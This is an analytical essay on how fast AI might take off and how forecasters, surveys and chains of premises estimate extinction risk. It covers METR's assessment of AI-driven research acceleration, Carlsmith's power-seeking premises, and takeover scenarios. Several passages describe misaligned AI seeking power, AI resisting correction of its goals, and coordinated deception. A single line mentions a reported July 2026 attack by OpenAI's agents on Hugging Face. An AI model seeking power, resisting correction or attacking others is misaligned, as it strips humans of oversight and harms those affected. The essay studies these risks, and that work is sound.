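Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If r is 2, the next two take 2.8 and 2 months, and the ten doublings needed for a thousandfold improvement take about 13 months in total. If r is 0.5, the next two take 8 and 16 months, and all ten take 341 years.

Values of r closer to 1 give much less extreme results. Ten doublings take just under two years if r is 1.25 and a little over eight years if it is 0.8. Progress can therefore be fast for a while even if r is slightly below 1, and superintelligence need not arrive within days if r is slightly above 1. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with r at 2, efficiency would become infinite in under 14 months. Growth has to stop at some limit on how efficient software can be.

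In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought estimated how large a software-only explosion could be. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6 at the point when AI can do all AI research, with a central value of about 1.2. They guessed that software improvements alone would have a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into the same period. Progress would fade quickly at the low end of their range for r and accelerate sharply at the high end, so the 60% estimate depends on very uncertain inputs.

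### What could hold the feedback back

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list human judgement, computing power and data among the research inputs that could run short. Computing power for experiments may be the most serious constraint. They cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Even if AI produced a thousand times as many ideas, developers would still have to test them on the same chips. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far extra labour can replace computing power was inconclusive.

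AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose two algorithms each use half of a system's compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that algorithm's compute use to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, speeding up and then stalling until AI can work on the other part.

Some algorithmic improvements work only in large training runs, so a software-only explosion, which adds no chips, could run out of improvements that work on its existing hardware. Developers also have to train a new model to benefit from most new methods, which takes time however capable the researchers are.

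Better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data needed to improve AI further. This economic feedback loop can keep a takeoff going when software improvements alone could not, but the takeoff would be slower because factories and power stations take years to build.

Ajeya Cotra, writing at Planned Obsolescence, thinks the physical side of takeoff explains much of the disagreement about risk. She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would then improve its own software for a few months and go on to produce centuries' worth of advances in physical technology within months or even days. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI must first also automate the physical production of chips and machines, so the same change would take years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only somewhat faster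 research. Cotra suspects that these sceptics often expect AGI soon but mean something fairly modest by it, which makes the wait from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

The r condition assumes that AI does all the research. While people still do much of it, each doubling of software efficiency produces only a fraction of a doubling in research effort. A feedback loop can then sustain itself only if r times that fraction is above 1.

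Cunningham and colleagues estimated this product in September 2026. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the numbers of researchers and chips have all roughly tripled each year. In their calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines results from many AI benchmarks. The feedback would sustain itself only if those 4.5 points doubled research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

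Cunningham and colleagues then looked at the period since February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Models had since gained 16 points, and in a survey at the AI company Anthropic, staff said its Claude models made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point, compounded, so each doubling of software efficiency raises research effort by about half. The product is roughly 0.56, and they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

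Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and employs Cunningham, had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and question framing. But the conclusion is sensitive to r. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would put r at about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9% already reached. If staff were only twice as productive, that 9% would fall to about 4%, and the feedback would again be too weak.

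The possibility of an intelligence explosion also interests people well outside the small group who build these models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has 22 authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also an author. The author list is a sign that people at AI companies and in academia take the question seriously, but it doesn't help to estimate r.

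METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed look inside a company. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

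If AI caused 80% of the extra pace, it alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the factor of 1.8 Davidson associated with automating 40% of AI research tasks, which he considered a somewhat aggressive guess for the start of his takeoff period. But METR measured one company's progress on well-defined tasks, while Davidson's starting point concerns the whole economy.

The pace of progress can also nearly double when feedback is too weak to sustain itself. In a model like Cunningham and colleagues', feedback of strength 0.56 multiplies the long-run growth that comes from adding staff and chips by 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3. Progress speeds up, but it would slow down again if the company stopped adding people and hardware. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise shows that rapid progress can occur without self-amplifying feedback, and that feedback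 can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration.

The 1.9 figure is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks anything from 1.3 to 3 is possible. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

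In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise unchanged trend. He was never convinced by that view, but accepts that it was a valid reading of the public models before the report. Outsiders can't examine the unreleased models, and METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), explained that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

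Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The measurements are too uncertain for the difference between slightly under two and slightly over to mean much.

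In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If research effort also doubled between those models, the increase would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, provided the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI points better. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and one person's output can rise much faster than a whole company's research. According to McCandlish's summary of its report, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

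### Forecasts before and after the new evidence

In 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. This is a much better question about takeoff than whether AI will reach some level by 2030 because it is directly about acceleration, although a temporary spurt would also count.

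The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revised its forecasts more often. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives by early 2028, less than a year after human-level AI. By the time the scenario was published, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median for the intelligence explosion to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project's new *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicts when several milestones will arrive, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, by the Japanese editor 一色, gives the model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. These dates are a little over three years apart, though the model's central estimate of the gap may be different. The group moved its dates back partly because it had become less optimistic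 about how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it.

A revision in mid-2026 added the time needed to train models with new algorithms, which made very short takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters also worried that the model might not include some steps that people can't do in parallel, so he gave a 25% probability to a minimum takeoff time of six months. The group said that all its forecasts assume developers go as fast as the technology allows.

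METR's report then sharply changed the group's view. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi quotes a prediction by the group's members that AI able to take over AI research completely will probably arrive in 2027. One member, Eli Lifland, had previously expected it around 2030. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work as well as top experts before 2028.

Those timelines also imply something about takeoff speed. Neither kind of AI existed when the group made its forecast in November 2026. If the AI researcher comes first, both must arrive within about 14 months of the forecast for the second prediction to come true. The forecasters must therefore give at least a 35–65% chance that the step from the AI researcher to the other kind of AI takes less than 14 months.

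Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one METR reported, so a large update was reasonable if the report is right. But the group's forecast for the start of the explosion has moved from about 2027 to the early 2030s and back, and much of the latest move is based on a report with most of its key evidence redacted. thezvi, who is very worried about AI, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration change the date dramatically.

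### From takeoff length to extinction risk

These models estimate how quickly AI gains abilities, not the probability of extinction, which also depends on how AI acts and how people respond. Davidson distinguished the growth of AI's capabilities from the growth of its effects on the world. If AI is aligned, he expected capabilities to take off in about three years, but thought deploying AI across nearly the whole economy would take about ten. Misaligned AI could have a sudden effect at any point after it became able to disempower people, because its effects would not depend on people adopting it.

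He also gave about a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when it first became able to disempower humanity. On that estimate, Yudkowsky's scenario, in which disaster comes before any economic upheaval, is unlikely but far from negligible.

To turn a forecast of takeoff length into an extinction risk, a forecaster also has to estimate the risk at each speed. Anna, from the earlier example, puts the risk at 20% for a fast takeoff and 5% for a slow one. If she counts a takeoff of less than a year as fast and uses Davidson's main estimate of 25%, her total risk is 8.75%, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. The 10% and 40% estimates in his table would give her 6.5% and 11%. Carla, who puts the two risks at 60% and 10%, would get 15% and 30% from the same two estimates. Carla's total varies more than three times as much as Anna's because she thinks a fast takeoff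 adds much more danger.

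## Estimates built from chains of assumptions

Several people have estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into steps, giving each step a probability and multiplying the probabilities. Takeoff speed makes some of the steps more or less likely, but it usually isn't a step itself, and most forecasters don't say which steps it affects.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and can model what power over people would let them do. He calls such a system misaligned if it would seek power in unintended ways in situations it actually encounters in use.

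Each of his probabilities assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of the systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
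| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The notes announcing the change give no new figures for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from them whether he had come to expect a faster takeoff.

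His argument doesn't assume a fast or sudden takeoff, a single actor far ahead of the rest, or AI that improves itself. Still, his reasons for each probability show where speed would matter.

Premise 1 is about timing, and premise 2 is mostly about whether planning and strategic awareness are useful. Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work, and a faster takeoff wouldn't change that doubt much. It could make premise 3 somewhat more likely, because developers can't test a system in every situation it will encounter, and those situations are harder to predict when the world is changing rapidly.

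Takeoff speed has larger effects on premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith gives premise 4 a 35% chance of being false, partly because he expects people to see a good number of warnings before a trillion-dollar failure. A fast takeoff would leave them less time to act on those warnings. Premise 5 is the only one where he mentions takeoff speed when explaining his number. He doesn't think a trillion-dollar failure has to grow into the loss of everything, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". Rapid progress would give people less experience of correcting failures and would disrupt society more generally. Premise 6 is a judgement about the value of the resulting future, so speed hardly affects it.

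Carlsmith doesn't give separate probabilities for fast and slow takeoffs, but his chain of premises limits how much takeoff speed could change the total. If a fast takeoff made premises 4 and 5 certain and changed nothing else, the total would be 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 20%, nearly four times his original estimate. Raising premise 4 to 80% and premise 5 to 60% would give 9.5%. The total could reach 49% only if the fast takeoff also made premise 3 certain.

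He is not confident that a slow takeoff would save people either. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and climate change reached the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, yet the problem is still getting worse. But he also notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build much less nuclear power than they might have. Forecasters could reasonably assign a probability well above or below 40% to a premise that depends on which of these precedents AI will follow.

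### Where Carlsmith's reviewers disagree

Twelve reviewers gave their own probabilities, though not all of them used his six premises as they stood. Their totals run from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a ratio of nearly four million. These are some of them, with Carlsmith's original numbers for comparison:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
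| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Differences in timelines explain little of the range in these estimates. Thorstad is more confident than Carlsmith in premise 1, that the systems will be possible by 2070, but he puts premise 3 at 1/400 of Carlsmith's figure and premise 5 at 1/80. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to about 44%, which is 8.5 times Carlsmith's product. His higher number for premise 1 contributes a factor of only 1.2, compared with 1.9 for premise 3 and 2.4 for premise 5.

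Two reviewers' objections involve takeoff speed. Aschenbrenner thought people could correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless AI improved itself explosively or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for a long time. His 20% for premise 5 therefore depends on a view about takeoff. Nate Soares, who gave a total above 77%, may have disagreed with Carlsmith about how plausible a sudden takeoff is. But he also expected governments and companies to respond so badly that they could fail even if alignment were not very hard.

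Forecasters may find it easier to agree on the ratio between the risks of fast and slow takeoff than on either risk. If speed affects only premises 4 and 5, changing the probability of any other premise multiplies both risks by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Garfinkel and Lifland could therefore agree that a fast takeoff is twice as dangerous as a slow one while their total risk estimates differed 75-fold.

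### When the steps depend on one another

A known weakness of long chains is that forecasters may treat linked steps as independent. Multiplying the probabilities gives an exact result even when the steps are linked, provided each number is the probability of a step given all the earlier ones. Forecasters make this mistake when they judge each step from today's standpoint instead of imagining a world in which several things have already gone wrong.

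Takeoff speed is a good example of a link. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and three safeguards must all fail for a catastrophe to happen. Each safeguard fails 90% of the time in a fast takeoff and 30% of the time in a slow one. (These numbers are invented.) Seen from today, each has a 60% chance of failing, and multiplying gives 0.6³, or 21.6%. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.3³ = 37.8%

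The first failure is evidence of a fast takeoff, raising its probability from 50% to 75%. The second safeguard then has a 75% chance of failing. If it fails too, a fast takeoff is 90% likely, and the third safeguard has an 84% chance of failing. Multiplying 60%, 75% and 84% gives the correct 37.8%. In this example, 96% of the catastrophes follow a fast takeoff, but a forecaster who estimated 60% for each safeguard might not have considered takeoff speed at all.

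Links can also work in the opposite direction. If a trillion-dollar failure frightened governments into strict controls, premise 4 would make premise 5 less likely, and ignoring the link would make the product too large. Carlsmith thinks governments might react this way, with recalls, new laws and even global bans that would have been out of the question before.

Some evidence suggests that real chains produce estimates that are too low. Kokotajlo's premises imply a total of 44%, but his stated total is 65%. In a later project, superforecasters reviewed the same argument and put the overall risk at 1%, but their median answers for the premises multiply to about 0.2%. Both gaps have other possible causes. Kokotajlo's total reflects some deference to other pessimists, the product of several medians need not equal the median total, and a catastrophe could happen in a way the premises don't cover.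 Still, the superforecasters' fivefold gap is a good reason to ask forecasters for the total directly as well as for the steps.

The number of steps also affects the estimate. Soares thought people should instead list everything that has to go right. Five things that are each 80% likely give a probability of catastrophe of about 33% if catastrophe requires all of them, but about 67% if survival does. Carlsmith tried to guard against this effect by restating his argument with fewer premises and in terms of success, though he doubted that it helped much. He also defended long chains in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, where he wrote that not breaking a claim into steps can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. That seems right, because a forecaster who gives a single number for doom has usually assumed several steps without estimating the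 probability of any of them.

### A scenario tree with a branch for speed

A tree can represent links between steps that a chain leaves out, because the probability of each step can differ between branches. One scenario tree, written in 2023 for an essay contest at the funder Open Philanthropy, divides AI catastrophes by how intense the competition is, then by whether takeoff is fast or slow, then by whether one advanced system or several emerge, and finally by whether the AI is misaligned. Competition counts as intense if companies or states try to win at all costs for more than a year.

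| Competition | Takeoff | Chance of a single leading system | Misaligned if single | Misaligned if several | Misaligned overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense (60%) | Fast (50%) | 60% | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Intense (60%) | Slow (50%) | 30% | 60% | 65% | 63.5% |
| Mild (40%) | Fast (30%) | 75% | 65% | 70% | 66.25% |
| Mild (40%) | Slow (70%) | 50% | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. In the first row, for example, it is 0.60 × 70% + 0.40 × 80% = 74%. The average of the four rows, weighted by their probabilities, gives the share of catastrophes in which the AI is misaligned, about 64%. If all takeoffs were fast and everything else stayed the same, that share would be 0.60 × 74% + 0.40 × 66.25%, or about 71%. If all were slow, it would be about 59%.

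So takeoff speed can change the probability of misalignment by about 12 percentage points. Faster takeoff raises that probability at every combination of competition and number of systems. It also makes a single leading system more likely, which partly offsets the increase because a single system is slightly less likely to be misaligned in this tree. Under intense competition, moving from slow to fast takeoff raises the probability of misalignment by 10.5 points, but would raise it by 13.5 if the chance of a single leading system stayed at 30%.

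The contest entry puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 26%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070, and the risk of one from which humanity never recovers at 11.7%. The 26% comes from forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus and a model of AI timelines, so changing the speed branch can't affect it. Speed could change the 11.7% by changing the share of catastrophes that are unrecoverable. As a rough test, suppose that share rises and falls in proportion to misalignment. The 11.7% then becomes 13.0% if every takeoff is fast and 10.8% if every takeoff is slow.

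Takeoff speed may still matter even though the range is only about two points, because every probability in the tree assumes that an AI catastrophe has happened. The tree's overall 42% for fast takeoff is therefore the share of catastrophes that follow a fast takeoff, not the chance that takeoff will be fast. A forecaster also needs that chance to work out how dangerous each speed is. If the chance of a fast takeoff were 25%, the risk of catastrophe would be 0.42 × 0.26 / 0.25, or about 44%, in a fast takeoff and about 20% in a slow one. If it were 42%, the risk would be 26% at either speed.

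Most of the reasons given for the branches would apply whether or not anything went wrong. For example, a slow takeoff with intense competition is expected to produce more rival systems because rivals would have time to catch up. The 42% may therefore just be a forecast of takeoff speed. If so, the tree assumes that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, so readers can't use it to find out whether they are.

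### Separate numbers for takeover, death and bad futures

Paul Christiano gave three probabilities in 2023 because people kept confusing his answers to different questions:

- An AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values or care much about people come to govern the world: 22%. Systems that humans build account for 15 points of this, and systems that AI builds later for the other 7.
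- The death of most people within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- An irreversibly damaged future within the same ten years: 46%. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths, and another 15% for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia.

Most people survive in half of Christiano's takeover scenarios. Anyone who quotes 46% as his probability of extinction is using a number more than twice his probability of mass death, meaning the death of more than half of humanity rather than all of it. He said the numbers had half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% the next.

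None of these numbers is conditional on takeoff speed, but rapid change contributes to them. Christiano expected the world to be changing so fast by the time powerful AI arrived that a lot would happen in the following ten years. The 9% and the 15% together make up more than half of his 46%, and they cover harm that rapid change could cause even if no AI took over. A chain like Carlsmith's, which ends in misaligned AI disempowering people, leaves out this part of the risk.

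Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give experts' estimates a common structure. They ask for the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within some period (p₁), that it takes over the most important decisions (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that an AI which starts out aligned can't correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄). This gives

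P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The second term covers delayed disasters. For example, an AI might grow the economy in a way that turns out years later to be poisoning people, and then resist any change to its goals.

Growiec and Prettner chose values that reproduce well-known estimates, and they warn readers not to attribute those values to the people who made the estimates. A hypothetical forecaster who is unsure of everything might set every probability to 50%, which gives a total of 19%. Another might be certain that the AI will arrive but put the chance of takeover at 30%, the chance of misalignment at 30%, and the chance that the AI can't correct itself at 50%, which gives 20%. The two would disagree about which policies would help, even though their totals are nearly the same.

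The result for a forecaster who is unsure about every step also depends on how many steps someone else has chosen. Putting 50% on each of Carlsmith's six premises gives 1.6%, about a twelfth of the 19%, so a person can't express complete uncertainty about AI risk just by writing 50% next to each step.

The formula has no term for takeoff speed. Growiec and Prettner connect takeover with explosive economic growth, but mostly in the opposite direction from the arguments about reaction time. They think growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, learning that growth had exploded would greatly raise the probability of doom, since it would show that takeover had already happened. But slowing growth would not necessarily make takeover less likely.

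### Estimates without a takeoff model

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for comparable past events, called a reference class, instead of building a chain of assumptions. Good forecasters often start with how frequently such events have happened and then adjust.

His reference classes give very different estimates. His weighted average for extinctions caused by a newly intelligent species is 6.7%, though in the worst case he includes, about 67% of large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived. Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovas, average about 0.005%. Past inventions that seemed threatening average about 4%. Since none of those inventions has caused human extinction, he uses a standard formula that estimates the risk from the next one as 0.5/(n + 1), where n is the number of such inventions so far. Counting 80 inventions gives 0.6%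 and counting seven gives 6%, so the estimate depends heavily on which inventions a forecaster considers threatening.

Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The same exercise suggests that superhuman AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources people now have, with averages from 16% to 26%. On these comparisons, AI is much more likely to gain extensive control than to kill everybody. Freitas-Groff places existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, between the two sets of figures.

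In this method, a forecaster who came to expect a faster takeoff could only change the weights on the reference classes, for example by treating human effects on other species as a better comparison than ordinary inventions. Freitas-Groff acknowledges the objection that people can simply answer each other with whichever reference classes suit them, but he thinks some are more plausible than others and that it is useful to see which ones a high or low estimate depends on.

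Public statements usually provide even less structure. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at "&gt;10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* explains that this was his own view rather than the company's, and that he considered the risk from current models low. His figure is about as high as Carlsmith's revised one, but covers a narrower outcome and a much earlier deadline.

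Hubinger's reason was that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* adds that he warned about future systems that could improve themselves, which implies some kind of takeoff but not a particular speed. A BBC summary, relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), attributes his estimate to how quickly AI is advancing, a reason that doesn't appear in the statements the other two outlets quote. His deadline does constrain timelines, because a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 requires at least a 10% chance that sufficiently dangerous AI arrives by then.

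Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September, that Geoffrey Hinton's latest figure was 10–20%, which he gave to CNN on 12 August. Scribner presents it as his P(doom), without a more exact outcome, a time limit or any reason related to takeoff speed. Hinton said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Growiec and Prettner had listed him at about 50% in April, but without a fixed definition, we can't tell whether he had become more optimistic or was answering a different question.

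### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Hinton's remark is close to the main objection to all these estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an estimate isn't authoritative just because it is stated as a probability. They worry that governments may mistake guesses about extinction for the output of a tested method. They published the essay in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, when they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous than the old ones. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP survey.

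Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability estimate. One is to use past cases, as car insurers do. Insurers' estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data they choose, which is accurate enough for insurance. But extinction from AI has no close precedent, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the Industrial Revolution about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Freitas-Groff's results partly support their view, since his highest estimate is more than 1,600 times his lowest.

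A probability can also be calculated from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because an asteroid is a purely physical system. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI developers, governments and future AI systems will behave, and multiplying six numbers doesn't supply one. That leaves personal judgement, and a sceptic has little reason to accept someone else's.

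Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a democratic state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing open models has to explain why to the people who lose by it, and a forecaster's 10% estimate of extinction risk is a weak explanation.

One reply is that decisions need some estimate. A government that leaves open models alone is also acting on a belief about the risk, even if no official writes it down. Carlsmith makes this point when he says our actions often express bets about the future. It is a good reply to anyone who wants to ignore the risk because it is hard to measure, but it doesn't support an estimate of 5% over one of 1% or 20%. Carlsmith largely agrees. He calls his numbers unstable, says small differences between estimates aren't meaningful,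 and admits that his premises are too imprecise for a prediction market. He also worries that he hears mostly from friends and colleagues who are already concerned about AI.

How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the downsides of the decision it informs. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify large investments in AI safety research, so a tenfold error in the estimate might not change that decision. The same error could easily change a decision to ban open models, the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

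The other reply is that breaking an estimate into steps makes it clear which one people disagree about. Thorstad and Soares would learn little from comparing 0.00002% with 77%, but Thorstad gives premise 3 only 0.1%, so an argument with him should begin there. This is probably the best reason to write out a chain, and it holds even if nobody believes the total. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because identifying the disputed step doesn't provide evidence about it.

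The evidence on takeoff speed is especially thin. To test a claim that fast takeoffs are twice as dangerous as slow ones, researchers would need to compare the outcomes of several takeoffs, and none has happened yet. They can get some evidence on premise 4 from how developers and governments respond to early failures. But premise 5, where Carlsmith gives speed its clearest role, concerns failures so large that people would have few chances to learn from them.

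## Surveys of AI researchers

Unlike most AI researchers, most people who publish step-by-step estimates have thought about AI risk for years. The best evidence of what AI researchers expect is a series of four surveys, most recently AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median researcher now gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of power. Researchers also seem to expect a slower takeoff than Davidson does. But the surveys have separate questions on speed and harm, so the published figures don't show whether the researchers who expect a fast takeoff are also the ones who expect a disaster.

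### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts emails surveys to researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two waves, in 2016 and 2022, covered two conferences and drew 352 and 738 responses. The third, in October 2023, added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. Each was offered $50.

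Researchers answered the fourth wave in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Even the newest answers therefore predate events such as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which might have changed some researchers' minds. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

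Respondents spend about 15 minutes on the survey and, unlike forecasters in some tournaments, earn nothing extra for accuracy. They also answer only once, whereas the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) went through three rounds.

### What they answer about extinction

In its most quoted question, AI Impacts asks researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person is randomly given one of three versions. The second replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the third adds a limit of 100 years. Nearly everyone also answers a separate question, in which they assume that human-level AI arrives and divide 100% among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g.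 human extinction)".

| Question | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome of human-level AI | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9.0% |

In 2023, the mean for the first question was about three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A news report that quotes the mean therefore makes the typical researcher sound much more worried than a report that quotes the median.

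The first two rows are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet researchers who saw the narrower question gave higher answers. With samples of 661 and 1,321 people, chance alone would produce a gap in means as large as the one in 2023 in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. Naming a specific cause probably makes disaster easier to imagine.

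The fourth question, by contrast, assumes human-level AI, which should raise the estimates, but the 2023 mean was only 9%. Respondents had to make the probabilities of several outcomes add up to 100%, which may have reminded them of the other possibilities. These effects are far smaller than the millionfold effect among members of the public who answered in odds, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that something similar might affect researchers to some degree.

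In the 2024 wave, according to Portfolio, the median for the first question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change in opinion, because many people answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of them raise their answers. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

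### Who answers and who doesn't

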